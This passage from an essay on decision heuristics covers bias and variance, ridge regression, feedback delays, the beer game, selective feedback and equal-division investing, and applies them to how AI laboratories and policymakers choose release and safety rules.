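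A standard result for regression shows how quickly more data can reverse this. If a regression estimates *k* weights from *n* past cases with noise of variance *s*, the variance of its predictions, averaged over those cases, is *ks*/*n*. With one weight for each of eight cues and a noise variance of 10, this average is 2 for 40 past cases and 0.2 for 400. A rule that estimates nothing has zero variance, but suppose it has a squared bias of 1. Its expected error is then lower than an unbiased regression's with 40 cases, equal with 80, and higher with 400.

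Similarly, early research found that tallying did well when there were no more than ten cases per cue, the cues overlapped, and they explained at most half of the variation in the outcome.

The tests on the 20 datasets counted correct choices rather than measuring squared error, so these formulas explain the pattern but not the exact percentages. To check the explanation for take-the-best, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it in two artificial environments with a more thorough version, which recalculates the validity of the remaining cues after each step to account for what earlier cues have settled. Take-the-best won in one environment and lost in the other. It had no bias in either, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference, so a simpler procedure does not always have lower variance.

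### Is it ever best to ignore information?

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that less information can give more accurate answers even when getting more takes no effort. Parpart and colleagues accept the experimental results but reject this explanation. They argue that ignoring information is never the best option. Regression did worse than the simple rule because it gave a small sample too much weight, and it could have given the sample less weight without discarding any of it.

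If the true value is 10 and there is no noise, a simple rule whose predictions average 8 with a variance of 1 has an expected squared error of 2² + 1 = 5. A complex rule whose predictions average 10 with a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 0² + 9 = 9. But if the two rules' errors are independent, a forecaster can do better than either by giving the simple rule two thirds of the weight and the complex rule one third, which brings the expected squared error down to about 3.2.

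Parpart and colleagues built such mixtures systematically. Their starting point was ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise

(squared error on past cases) + *θ* × (sum of the squared weights)

With *θ* at zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger *θ* expresses a stronger assumption, or prior, before seeing the data that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues also fixed the direction of each cue in advance. They proved that as *θ* grows without limit, the weights shrink towards zero but become equal in size relative to one another. A choice between two options depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so the limit is tallying. Tallying is therefore equivalent to regression with a prior so strong that the data don't affect the relative weights.

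When the whole range between regression and tallying was tested on the same 20 datasets, something in between did best in every dataset and at every sample size. Regression also beat tallying, unlike in the 1999 tests, because this time it did not have to estimate the directions of the cues. Tallying's original success seems to have come partly from regression getting some of those directions wrong.

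This weakens the case for following a simple rule rigidly when there are data to learn from. It weakens the case less when data are scarce, because someone still has to decide how far to trust the assumption over the data. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues made that choice matter less by using tallying and take-the-best as the starting assumption and letting the data move the weights away from it. On the 20 datasets, these mixtures predicted well however strong the assumption was. Ordinary ridge regression got worse when the assumption was too strong, because it pulls every weight towards zero, which is rarely a sensible guess.

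Expected-value calculations in AI strategy usually use probabilities from experts and rarely from regressions, but they can still suffer from something very like variance. In the invented release calculation, the value of releasing immediately ranged from +0.9 to −9 depending on which expert supplied the probability of an attack. A laboratory could reduce this spread by averaging the experts' answers or by pulling extreme ones towards a default. It could also remove the spread by following a fixed rule instead of the calculation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how far the rule is from the right answer, which cannot be determined from the theory.

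### How much data each rule needs

With eight cues, regression has to estimate eight weights and allow for overlap among 28 pairs of cues. Take-the-best needs each cue's direction and a ranking of the cues by validity, out of 40,320 possible rankings. Tallying needs only the eight directions. Equal division needs no past data. In an interview with Fractal, an AI company, Gigerenzer points out that equal division may be biased but cannot have estimation error.

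Take-the-best had more to learn than tallying in the 20 datasets and still came out two points ahead, so needing less data does not necessarily make a rule better. But when there are too few past cases to rank the cues, a method that doesn't need a ranking becomes more attractive. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe one for new tasks, in which a person looks at cues until two point to the same option, then chooses that option. It works well when people know little about the cues' validity and looking at another cue takes little effort.

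Tallying can use a cue only if its direction is known, but people can sometimes work out the direction without any data. Parpart and colleagues give the example of a football team's league position, since a higher position is unlikely to reduce a team's chance of winning. A laboratory comparing two release plans may be confident that longer outside testing makes a plan safer. It may be much less sure whether publishing the software flaws that a model has found does so, because both defenders and attackers would read about them.

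### Using a rule and knowing that it deserves trust

Finding out whether a rule works well can take a lot of feedback, even if following it takes little or none. For example, to learn whether equal division beats the alternatives, somebody has to try them all and compare the results.

Suppose one rule is right 71 percent of the time and another 68 percent, the gap between take-the-best and regression. For that gap to be twice its standard error, a researcher who tests the rules on separate sets of decisions needs about

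4 × (0.71 × 0.29 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 0.03² ≈ 1,900

decisions for each rule. Testing both rules on the same decisions reduces the number, and a bigger gap reduces it much more. But a laboratory that makes a few major releases a year will not learn from its own record which of two reasonable rules is slightly better.

Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, say that we verify a heuristic's match with its environment by how well it succeeds. This seems right, but it means that we need feedback to verify that match even for a rule that uses no data.

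Knowledge of the environment can partly replace a record of success. For example, if a linear model's weights fall off as steeply as 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the cues' validities have the same order, take-the-best will make the same choices as the model. Someone who knows this about an environment can trust take-the-best there as much as the linear model, but they need data or a good theory to know it. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) reports that conditions favourable to take-the-best are common in a large and varied collection of machine-learning datasets. That is some reason to expect the rule to work on a new problem, provided that the problem resembles those in the collection.

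No rule can avoid this dependence on the environment. The philosophical paper *Cognitive success* cites mathematical proofs that no method of learning from experience is reliable everywhere. *The roots of rationality* notes that every assumption a method makes is misleading in some environment. A rule that takes little from the data must get its accuracy from its built-in assumptions. According to Parpart and colleagues, tallying and take-the-best do well because their assumptions happen to suit many real environments.

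### When the target differs from the cases learned from

The 20-dataset comparison tested each method on new cases from the dataset it had learned from. In Hogarth and his colleagues' terms, the learning and target settings matched, apart from random error. The comparison is therefore good evidence about prediction from scarce data in a stable world, but not much evidence about prediction in a changing one. Gigerenzer himself stresses the difference between predictions about new members of the same population and predictions about a different population, as when doctors at one hospital use a formula developed at another.

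If the true value changes after the two rules in the mixture example have been fitted, the simple rule still predicts 8 on average, with a variance of 1, and the complex rule still predicts 10 on average, with a variance of 9.

| True value in the target setting | Squared error of the simple rule | Squared error of the complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as in the past | 2² + 1 = 5 | 0² + 9 = 9 |
| 14 | 6² + 1 = 37 | 4² + 9 = 25 |
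| 6 | 2² + 1 = 5 | 4² + 9 = 25 |

The simple rule's variance stays low even if the true value changes, but its bias depends on what the true value is now. The rule is more accurate than the fuller calculation if the true value is below 11, and less accurate if it is above. Past data can show that the rule used to be 2 units too low, but not that it is now 6 units too low, or 2 units too high.

If the truth is equally likely to move to 14 or to 6, the simple rule's average error is 21 and the complex rule's is 25. Both errors are much larger than before the change, but the gap between them is still 4, so a shift in an unknown direction gives the simple rule no extra advantage here.

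Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If a laboratory is predicting how much harm a release will cause, a prediction of 8 is much worse when the true value is 14 than when it is 2. The laboratory may reasonably prefer a rule that overestimates harm to a more accurate one that sometimes underestimates it badly.

Todd and Gigerenzer argue that a simple rule that uses only the main cues can "ride out a degree of environmental change", because important cues are likely to stay important while the many small influences on an outcome come and go. For example, April is rainy in northern places year after year, but the flowers in May depend on a varying combination of temperature, seeds and insects.

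Simple rules can tolerate a change in a cue's strength much better than a reversal of its direction. Suppose that attendance used to matter three times as much as class size in predicting dropouts and now matters only twice as much. A regression fitted to the old data has the wrong weights, but tallying has lost nothing because both cues still point the same way. If large classes instead change from a sign of a poor school to a sign of a popular one, tallying will count class size in the wrong direction.

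The statistician David Hand also favors simple methods, but for a different reason. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006), he argues that the first and simplest steps in building a prediction method usually bring most of the gain. On ten randomly chosen datasets, he compared a simple linear method from the 1930s with the best result he could find in the literature. The linear method achieved at least 85 percent of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common category. A complex method's remaining advantage comes from finer details, and Hand thinks it may vanish if the new cases come from a different distribution.

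Lending is one of his main examples. A published *Comment* on his paper explains that lenders need time to collect enough applications to build a model, and that they may change their procedures in the meantime. By the time the model is ready, the applicants may have changed too.

Hand claims only that statisticians have exaggerated the practical benefits of complex methods. In his *Rejoinder* to critics, he accepts that if a complex method fails in a changing population, someone could build one that updates itself or restrain the method's weights more heavily. Updating helps only if new information arrives before it is out of date.

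### A model of drift and delay

A company wants to predict how many attacks its network will face next week. The underlying rate changes each week by a random step with mean zero and variance *q*. The company's count for any week is a noisy measure of that rate, with noise of variance *r*. It predicts by averaging its last *n* counts, each of which arrives *d* weeks late. The expected squared error in its prediction of the underlying rate is

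*r*/*n* + *q*[(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/(6*n*) + *d*]

The first term is the error from noisy counts, which falls as the company averages more of them. The second term is the error from relying on old data. With no delay, the latest count is one random step behind the week the company wants to predict, the count before that is two steps behind, and so on. So all *n* counts predate the latest step, all but one predate the step before it, and only the oldest count predates the earliest step. A step that *j* of the *n* counts predate leaves the average off by *j*/*n* of the step's size, which adds *q*(*j*/*n*)² to the expected squared error. Adding these amounts for *j* from 1 to *n* gives *q* times the fraction in the brackets. A delay of *d* weeks adds *d* further steps that all the counts predate.

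Let *r* be 4 and start with no delay.

| Number of counts averaged | Stable rate (*q* = 0) | Slow drift (*q* = 1) | Fast drift (*q* = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.25 | 22 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.875 | 31 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 3.69 | 51.5 |

When the rate is stable, more data are always better. With slow drift it is best to average four counts, and with fast drift to use only the latest. The best *n* is generally close to √(3*r*/*q* + ½). Old counts are misleading when the rate moves quickly, so the company has few relevant observations however long its records are. Instability can therefore favour a simpler rule, and Gigerenzer recommends one of this kind for predicting influenza.

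A delay adds *qd* to the error, whatever the number of counts, so late feedback does more harm when the rate drifts faster. If the counts arrive five weeks late, the extra error is zero when the rate is stable, 5 with slow drift and 80 with fast drift. The best possible error with fast drift therefore rises from 20 to 100.

An expected squared error of 100 means that predictions are typically off by about 10 attacks. If the company had a fixed number that was usually within 10 of the truth, it could do better by always predicting that number and ignoring its counts. Late feedback in an unstable environment can therefore favour a rule that uses no data. But a rate that keeps wandering will eventually move away from any fixed number, and the company would need timely counts to notice when this had happened.

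The model assumes that the steps have no overall direction. If the rate also rises by 2 every week, an average of four counts that arrive five weeks late will be too low by 2 × (2.5 + 5) = 15 on average. A company that knows about the trend can add 15 to its prediction, so the rule needs only one more number. This is the learnable change that Hogarth and his colleagues describe. Much in AI strategy may therefore depend on whether people can predict the direction of change, even when they cannot predict each step.

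The model also assumes that the company knows roughly how fast the rate is drifting. Without that knowledge, the company cannot tell whether to average one count or eight. It could estimate the speed from its records, but only if the speed has been fairly steady.

### Do Gigerenzer and Kahneman and Klein contradict each other?

According to Gigerenzer's *stable-world principle*, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. When an environment changes quickly, he thinks it is rational to "decrease complexity and ignore past data". But Kahneman and Klein trust intuition only in regular environments. Both simple rules and intuitions can be heuristics, so Gigerenzer seems to recommend heuristics in the same environments where Kahneman and Klein distrust them.

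Part of the conflict disappears because Gigerenzer compares methods, whereas Kahneman and Klein ask whether a judgment is accurate enough to rely on. In the attack model, faster drift makes the simplest rule the best one, but it also raises the lowest available error from 2.875 to 20. A strategist in an unstable environment may therefore be right to prefer a simple rule and still have little reason to trust its answer. Kahneman and Klein say much the same about low-validity environments, where formulas outperform people but achieve only limited accuracy.

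The two claims also concern different kinds of heuristic. Kahneman and Klein distinguish the pattern recognition they study from Gigerenzer's recognition heuristic, the rule of choosing the name one knows. In statistical terms, a chess master's intuition resembles a complex method more than tallying, because it contains a great deal of detail from past games. We should then expect it to need a stable environment and plenty of data, as complex methods do. On this reading, Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuition are close to Gigerenzer's conditions for complex algorithms.

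Gigerenzer might not accept this comparison. He holds that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, and he cites studies in which firefighters and handball players rely on the first option that comes to mind and make more mistakes when they deliberate longer. But these people have practised the same kinds of task many times and seen the results quickly. Their success fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions and does not show that a first thought is reliable in a situation nobody has met before.

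Even Gigerenzer's simple rules work only if the relation they rely on holds, though much else can be unstable. *Embodied Heuristics* describes predators that catch prey by keeping it at a constant angle, the same method fielders use to catch a ball. The prey can turn in any direction at any moment, but the method still works because the geometry of interception never changes. Kahneman and Klein similarly count warfare and poker as both highly uncertain and highly valid.

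Anyone who follows Gigerenzer's advice still has to choose a rule. In the attack model, the rule "use only the latest count" is right for fast drift and wrong for slow drift. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that people select heuristics through a mostly unconscious process that researchers are far from fully understanding. If a strategist picks a rule because it feels suited to the situation, that choice is an intuitive judgment, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to it.

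## Laboratory experiments: delayed feedback, changed conditions and the choice of rule

Shanteau's comparison of occupations could not show which feature of a task makes experience valuable. In a laboratory, psychologists can delay feedback while keeping the rest of the task the same. They can also change the environment halfway through and see whether people abandon a rule that no longer works.

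### Fighting fires with late reports

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delayed feedback because people who run complex technology cannot avoid it. Brehmer (1989) pointed out in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* that in some industrial processes, an operator may not see the effect of an action until hours later. His experiments used a simulated forest fire in which the participant, as fire chief, follows the fire on a map, sends out firefighting units and reads their reports. The fire keeps spreading while the units travel.

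Brehmer and Elg (2005), in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds of delay. *Dead time* is the wait before anything starts to respond to a decision. A *time constant* is the time the decision then needs to take effect, such as the units' journey to the fire. An *information delay* is the time between the effect and the report of it. A fire chief who gives an order and hears nothing cannot tell which delay is the cause. The chief should send more units if the units are slow, but may not need to if only the reports are slow, because the fire may already be out.

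Participants in the early experiments quickly learned to cope with slow units by sending many at once. *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004) reports that they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. It suggests that people can watch a unit cross the map but have to infer that a report is old.

Even the visible delay was hard to learn precisely. Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires that needed only one, and 4.2 to distant fires that needed four. Brehmer and Elg then gave 46 students 60 fires each. After every decision, the program either displayed the word "good" or made the student watch the correct response. Although this feedback was immediate and clear, the students' responses did not change measurably over the 60 fires. They mostly followed a rule that Brehmer and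 Elg call "better safe than sorry", and sent more units than they needed.

Prompt feedback therefore does not guarantee skill, at least not within 35 minutes of training. The students did put fires out with their crude rule, without understanding the delays. The rule works when there are units to spare and sending too many does no harm. A government that reacts to every AI incident with emergency legislation can't assume that these conditions hold.

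### Acting again before the first action has worked

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, uses the example of a hungry diner to explain how delay can turn a sensible rule into a bad one. The diner orders a meal, and when the waiter passes again before the food arrives, he is still hungry and orders another. By the time the first dinner comes, several more are on their way. His rule, "order if hungry", responds to his current hunger but doesn't account for the meals he has already ordered.

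John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, looked for this mistake in the Beer Distribution Game in a study published in 1989. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they start buying eight a week for the rest of the game.

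Sterman collected 48 games over four years and analysed the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players in those games were MIT students and business executives. Customers never ordered more than eight cases, but factories' orders peaked at 32 on average. Gluts followed shortages, and the average team's costs were ten times those of a benchmark he calculated by simulation.

He found that a simple rule described most players' orders well:

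order = expected demand + *a* × (target − stock − *b* × orders pending)

Here *a* is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and *b* is the share of pending orders that the player takes into account. Suppose a firm is 12 cases short, tries to close the whole gap every week (*a* = 1), and waits four weeks for deliveries. Leaving ordinary demand aside, it will order these extra amounts before the first delivery arrives:

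| Share of pending orders counted (*b*) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.34 | 12 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 28.6 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |

The average value of *b* among Sterman's players was 0.34. Only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of their pending orders.

The players did not need to give up their heuristic. Sterman's benchmark used the same rule, with *b* set to 1 and the other parameters chosen well. The rule doesn't require a forecast of the whole supply chain or knowledge of what the other players are thinking. But because of the delay, it fails if it ignores orders that have been placed but not yet received.

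The players did not realize this. After each game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and blamed their losses on erratic customer demand. Some refused to believe the true figures. The players had received accurate numbers about their own stock and costs, but they attributed changes in those numbers to outside events when the changes mostly resulted from their own orders. Better demand forecasts, which many of them asked for, would not have stopped the over-ordering.

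Sterman did not vary the length of the delay. His players also had to guess at demand, which might have explained some of their errors. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that explanation by telling every player the distribution of demand. Orders still varied more further up the supply chain, and players still gave too little weight to pending orders, even when they could see each other's inventories.

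Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders. He thinks the problem arises when many firms respond to the same shortage without knowing what the others have ordered. Something similar could happen in AI policy. If a dozen funders notice a shortage of safety researchers and each starts a three-year training programme, they will all still see a shortage until the programmes finish, and each may reasonably start a second one.

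### Delay and side effects

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, separately varied two features of a similar task. Each participant adjusted a factory's production over 30 rounds to keep its stock near a target. Production could also affect sales. This side effect could be absent, weak or strong, could raise or lower sales, and could take zero, two or four rounds to appear. Diehl told participants the strength and the delay before every trial. Nine MIT students completed all 13 combinations, each of which took about 25 minutes, and part of their pay depended on their results.

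A score of 1 meant that a student had kept costs as low as the best possible rule would have. Scores averaged 0.70 with no side effect, about 0.61 with a weak one and about 0.48 with a strong one. The delay made almost no difference, with average scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 for delays of zero, two and four rounds.

Diehl's study had only nine participants, so it could easily have missed a real effect of delay. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) used a related inventory task and found that longer delays and stronger side effects both lowered performance. The earlier result still suggests that slow feedback isn't the whole problem, because Diehl's students did worst when their own decisions strongly changed the situation they were trying to control, even if the change was immediate. An AI laboratory whose releases provoke its rivals is in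 that position, and it isn't told beforehand how strong the effect will be.

More information about results may not help much. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* cites earlier findings that feedback on outcomes did not improve performance in tasks of this type. In its experiment, participants managed simulated software projects. Those who received "cognitive feedback", meaning information about how the parts of the task were related, performed best, followed by those who had received guidance in advance. Participants in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) could not cope with the complexity of their task in either of the two formats in which they saw their results, even though the reasons they gave for their decisions showed they were aware of that complexity.

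### When rejected cases are never observed

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth examined selective feedback in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). They showed that an employer who never learns how rejected applicants would have performed can stay confident in a selection method with little or no value.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs, and 800 of the applicants would do well if hired. The employer uses a test that has nothing to do with the work and hires the 200 highest scorers.

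| | Would succeed | Would fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired (200) | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Rejected (800) | 640 | 160 | 80% |

The employer sees only the top row, where four out of five new employees do well, so the test seems to work. With the missing row, the employer would see that the test makes no difference. If the firm also trains its new staff, and the training prevents half of the failures, the success rate rises to 90 percent and the useless test looks even better.

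The same missing row can make a good test look bad. If only 5 percent of applicants could do a very difficult job, a test that raised the success rate to 15 percent would triple the employer's chances of hiring someone suitable. But the employer would see 85 percent of the recruits fail and might well stop using the test. In both cases, the success rate among those hired depends heavily on what share of applicants were suitable, which the employer doesn't know.

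The employer could find out whether the test works by hiring some low scorers at random. If 50 of them joined and about 40 did well, that would show the test doesn't work. A laboratory that screens its models for dangerous capabilities can't easily do the same, because releasing models that failed would be reckless. A clean record among the models it does release is weak evidence that the screening works, since serious disasters may be rare whatever the test measures. Giving a failed model to a small group of trusted testers is a safer way to get some of the missing data, but that group excludes the people who most want to misuse the model.

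### Learning which rule to use

In *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies* (2006), Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked volunteers to use a handful of cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, and told them whether each answer was right. A rule like take-the-best earned the most in some versions of the task, and weighing all the cues did in others. The volunteers' answers improved considerably with feedback. In all four studies, once people had enough practice, the rule that performed best in the task also best predicted their choices.

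Rieskamp and Otto explain this by reinforcement. A person has an expectation for each rule in their repertoire, and the chance of using a rule is its expectation divided by the sum of all the expectations. Whenever using a rule brings a reward, its expectation goes up by the amount of the reward. People therefore use rewarded rules more often without having to analyse the environment.

This is good evidence that people can match a rule to an environment without being able to say why it fits, but the learning required dozens of similar decisions with immediate feedback on each. The arithmetic of reinforcement also suggests that people will be slow to change rules. Suppose rules A and B both start with an expectation of 10, and A then earns 90 while B earns 10. The expectations are now 100 and 20, and a person who chooses in proportion to them uses A five times out of six. Then the environment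 changes, so that A earns nothing and B earns 1 every time. If failures do not reduce an expectation, B must succeed 80 times to catch up, and at first the person uses it in only one decision out of six. On average, the person will need about 240 decisions to become as likely to use B as A. Penalties for failure would speed this up, but someone who decides twice a year would still follow the wrong rule for a very long time.

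Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested how people respond to a change in payoffs in *Adaptive Flexibility and Maladaptive Routines in Selecting Fast and Frugal Decision Strategies* (2006). Across two experiments, 241 participants played a stock market game in which they chose shares using several cues. Most adapted well to the initial payoffs, but many kept to their old routine when the payoffs changed so that a different rule would earn more.

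This is a bigger problem for step 3 of the argument than if trust merely failed to carry over, because success in one environment can leave a person worse off in the next than a beginner would be. An executive who learned in consumer software to release early and repair later may, because the rule worked so well there, keep applying it to models whose mistakes cannot be repaired.

### Can anyone compute the right set of rules?

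If learning from experience is slow, perhaps a strategist could work out in advance which rules suit an environment. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) asked how hard that would be. They modelled an environment as a list of situations, each with its cues and the actions that would be good enough. The task is to find a small set of short rules, and a way of choosing among them, that leads to a good-enough action in at least a given share of the situations.

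They proved that this problem is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no procedure can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Eight cues can be ranked in 40,320 ways and their directions assigned in 256 ways, which makes about 10 million versions of take-the-best and about 53 trillion pairs of versions. These numbers illustrate the difficulty but don't prove it, since clever methods can sometimes avoid most of a large search.

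The "demon" of the title is an imaginary being with unlimited powers of calculation. Defenders of heuristics often complain that expected-utility theory requires such a demon. Otworowska and colleagues reply that putting together a perfectly fitted set of heuristics may require one too, even though each rule is easy to use once somebody has it.

A defender of heuristics can answer that the proof concerns the worst case. Real environments may have structure that makes good rules easy to find, and people can copy rules from others. This seems fair for medicine or lending, where many people have tried many rules. The answer helps less in a new field, where someone would first have to know that the environment has such structure. The proof doesn't support explicit calculation either, because it gives no reason to think that listing every outcome of an AI release would be easier.

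### Choosing rules by their record

A more modest approach is to keep several methods and rely on whichever has done best so far. But simply choosing the method that did best last time can do much worse than sticking with one of them. If one forecasting method is right only in odd weeks and another only in even weeks, a person who always uses whichever method was right last week will always be wrong, even though each method is right half the time.

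In *The Revenge of Ecological Rationality* (2016), Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn studied better ways of selecting methods by their past success. They found that none is best in every environment, so the way of selecting must itself be fitted to the environment. But one approach is guaranteed to do at least as well in the long run as the best of the methods it combines, even if the environment changes all the time. It averages the methods' predictions, giving more weight to those whose record is further ahead of the average's own.

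In the short run it may lag behind. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, *m* methods and *n* rounds, one form of the guarantee limits the average shortfall to

√(*m*/*n*)

For four methods, this is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds, 0.2 after 100 and 0.63 after ten, when the guarantee is almost useless. The approach also needs a score for every method in every round. Weather forecasters have this, since they can check all of today's forecasts against tomorrow's weather, including those nobody used. But a laboratory that delays a model doesn't learn what would have happened if it had released the model early. The guarantee also only compares the average with the methods that went into it, all of which may be bad.

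So the approach suits repeated forecasts about AI, such as next quarter's benchmark scores, much better than one-off decisions about whether to release a model.

### The replies from ecological rationality

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple heuristics work in an indifferent world, as when catching a ball, but fail against intelligent opponents, as when catching a liar. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, draw the opposite conclusion, because opponents are less predictable than balls and unpredictability tends to favour simple methods. In the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player chooses the best response to the others' strategies. Following it is only sure to be the best choice if the opponent follows it too, and many games have more than one equilibrium.

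*A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* (Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig, 2020) tested this in a computer tournament. Ten strategies played each other in 969 kinds of environment, from cooperative to competitive, with up to 80 percent of the payoffs hidden. One simple rule, called Level 1, picks the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent chose at random. If a firm would earn 6 or 0 by raising its price, depending on its rival, and 4 or 3 by holding it, the averages are 3 and 3.5, so a firm using Level 1 holds its price. Level 1 and some other simple rules performed well compared with the Nash equilibrium.

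This answers Sterelny's general claim well, but it is less convincing for someone worried about AI strategy. The tournament measured how well rules do on average over a huge number of randomly drawn games. An AI laboratory plays only a few games, which are not randomly drawn, and a rule that does well on average can be disastrous in one of them.

Hertwig and colleagues also ask whether people can learn the structure of an environment without feedback. In *Exploiting Risk–Reward Structures in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Leuker, Pachur and colleagues (2018) had found some evidence that they can. Participants first looked at many gambles and put a price on them. For some participants, large prizes always came with small chances of winning, as they usually do in lotteries. When these participants later saw gambles with the chances missing, they treated a large prize as a sign of a small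 chance, although no one had taught them to. People can therefore learn a useful rule without feedback on their choices, but they need to see many examples, and the rule misleads them if the next gamble comes from an environment with a different pattern.

### How closely the tasks resemble strategy

Sterman's players staked $1 each, and a game took about 90 minutes. Many participants in these experiments were students. People who run laboratories or ministries have more at stake, more time and a staff to advise them. The low stakes and the use of students may matter less than they seem to, since Sterman's sample included senior executives and he cites several experiments in which larger rewards did not improve decisions and sometimes made them worse. Time may matter more, since Diehl's students improved significantly with practice over their 13 trials.

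Other differences make the laboratory tasks easier than AI strategy. Every player in the beer game knew what a surplus and a shortage would cost. Rieskamp and Otto's volunteers knew that each question had a right answer and that they would soon hear it. Nobody has written down how to score the outcomes of AI competition, and the people involved disagree about what should count. We cannot estimate from laboratory performance how often strategists will go wrong, but it would be surprising if they found it easier to allow for delays and side effects that nobody had described to them.

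### Simulated experience

Simulation can also provide experience. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), Hogarth and Soyer had participants answer seven well-known probability problems, once from the written description and once after running a simulation. One was the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday. In a group of 25 the answer is about 57 percent, far higher than most people guess. The simulation helped people with statistical training as well as those without. In a second experiment, people used the results of a regression analysis to make inferences about investments, and simulated outcomes again helped them more than the usual statistical description.

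The simulations added no facts to the descriptions, but they presented information that people found hard to use in a form they could learn from. For AI strategy, simulation is therefore more promising for understanding an explicit calculation than for discovering the probabilities. A strategist who has settled on a model of how rivals respond to a release could play through it many times and might notice, as a player of the beer game could, that measures already under way are creating the apparent need for another.

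Rare events limit even this use. In the invented release calculation, release and delay are equally good when an immediate release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an attack. At that probability, someone who watches 100 simulated releases has a 90 percent chance of seeing no attack, and will probably conclude that release is the better choice.

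## Field tests: simple rules where conditions shift or events are rare

Defenders of simple rules can point to successes with real investments, epidemics and banks, which are all less orderly than chess. If simple rules work there, they might also work in AI strategy. The strength of this evidence depends on which alternatives each rule was compared with, how many outcomes the researchers could check, and whether the rule was set before the results were known.

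### Dividing money equally

Investing is the best-known case. The 1/*N* rule divides money equally among *N* assets. The standard alternative, published by the economist Harry Markowitz in 1952, calculates the mix with the best trade-off between return and risk. It uses each asset's expected return, how much that return varies (its variance), and how each pair of assets moves together (their covariance). For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, none of which the 1/*N* rule needs.

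*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 portfolio models against dividing money equally among the assets, using seven datasets of monthly returns. The models were Markowitz's original and later extensions of it, many designed to limit the damage from bad estimates. None did consistently better than equal division.

An earlier draft of the study, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), describes the procedure. The researchers fitted each model to the previous 120 months, recorded how its portfolio did in the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the exercise. This gave them between 144 and about 380 monthly results per dataset. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. For four of the datasets, the draft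 reports these monthly ratios:

| Dataset | Equal division | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method using only past returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| National stock markets | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Three broad US portfolios | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Twenty-four US portfolios | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Markowitz's method is bound to beat a simple rule when its inputs are set with hindsight. Investors who had to estimate those inputs from past returns lost the whole advantage, and usually did worse than the simple rule.

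An example from the draft explains why. Suppose two assets have the same expected return of 8 percent and the same volatility, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the estimated returns and *c* is the correlation, Markowitz's method puts this share of the money into the first asset:

(*m*₁ − *c* *m*₂) / [(1 − *c*)(*m*₁ + *m*₂)]

With both estimates at 8, the share is one half, which is correct. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first return at 9, the share becomes 1.08/0.17, or 635 percent. To follow this result, the investor would have to put more than six times their wealth into the first asset and fund this by selling borrowed units of the second. An error of one percentage point is enough to make the portfolio absurd. The invented calculation for releasing an AI model was similarly fragile.

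DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data Markowitz's method would need to overtake equal division. They estimated about 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months for 50, or roughly 250 and 500 years. Their formula is simple when the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns. If *S* is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and *E* is that of equal division, the number of months needed is

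*N* / (*S*² − *E*²)

With 25 assets, *S* = 0.15 and *E* = 0.12, this is 25/0.0081, or about 3,100 months. If the best portfolio had a ratio of 0.25 instead, 520 months would be enough. So the famous "500 years" figure depends on how many assets there are and how much better than equal division the best portfolio could be.

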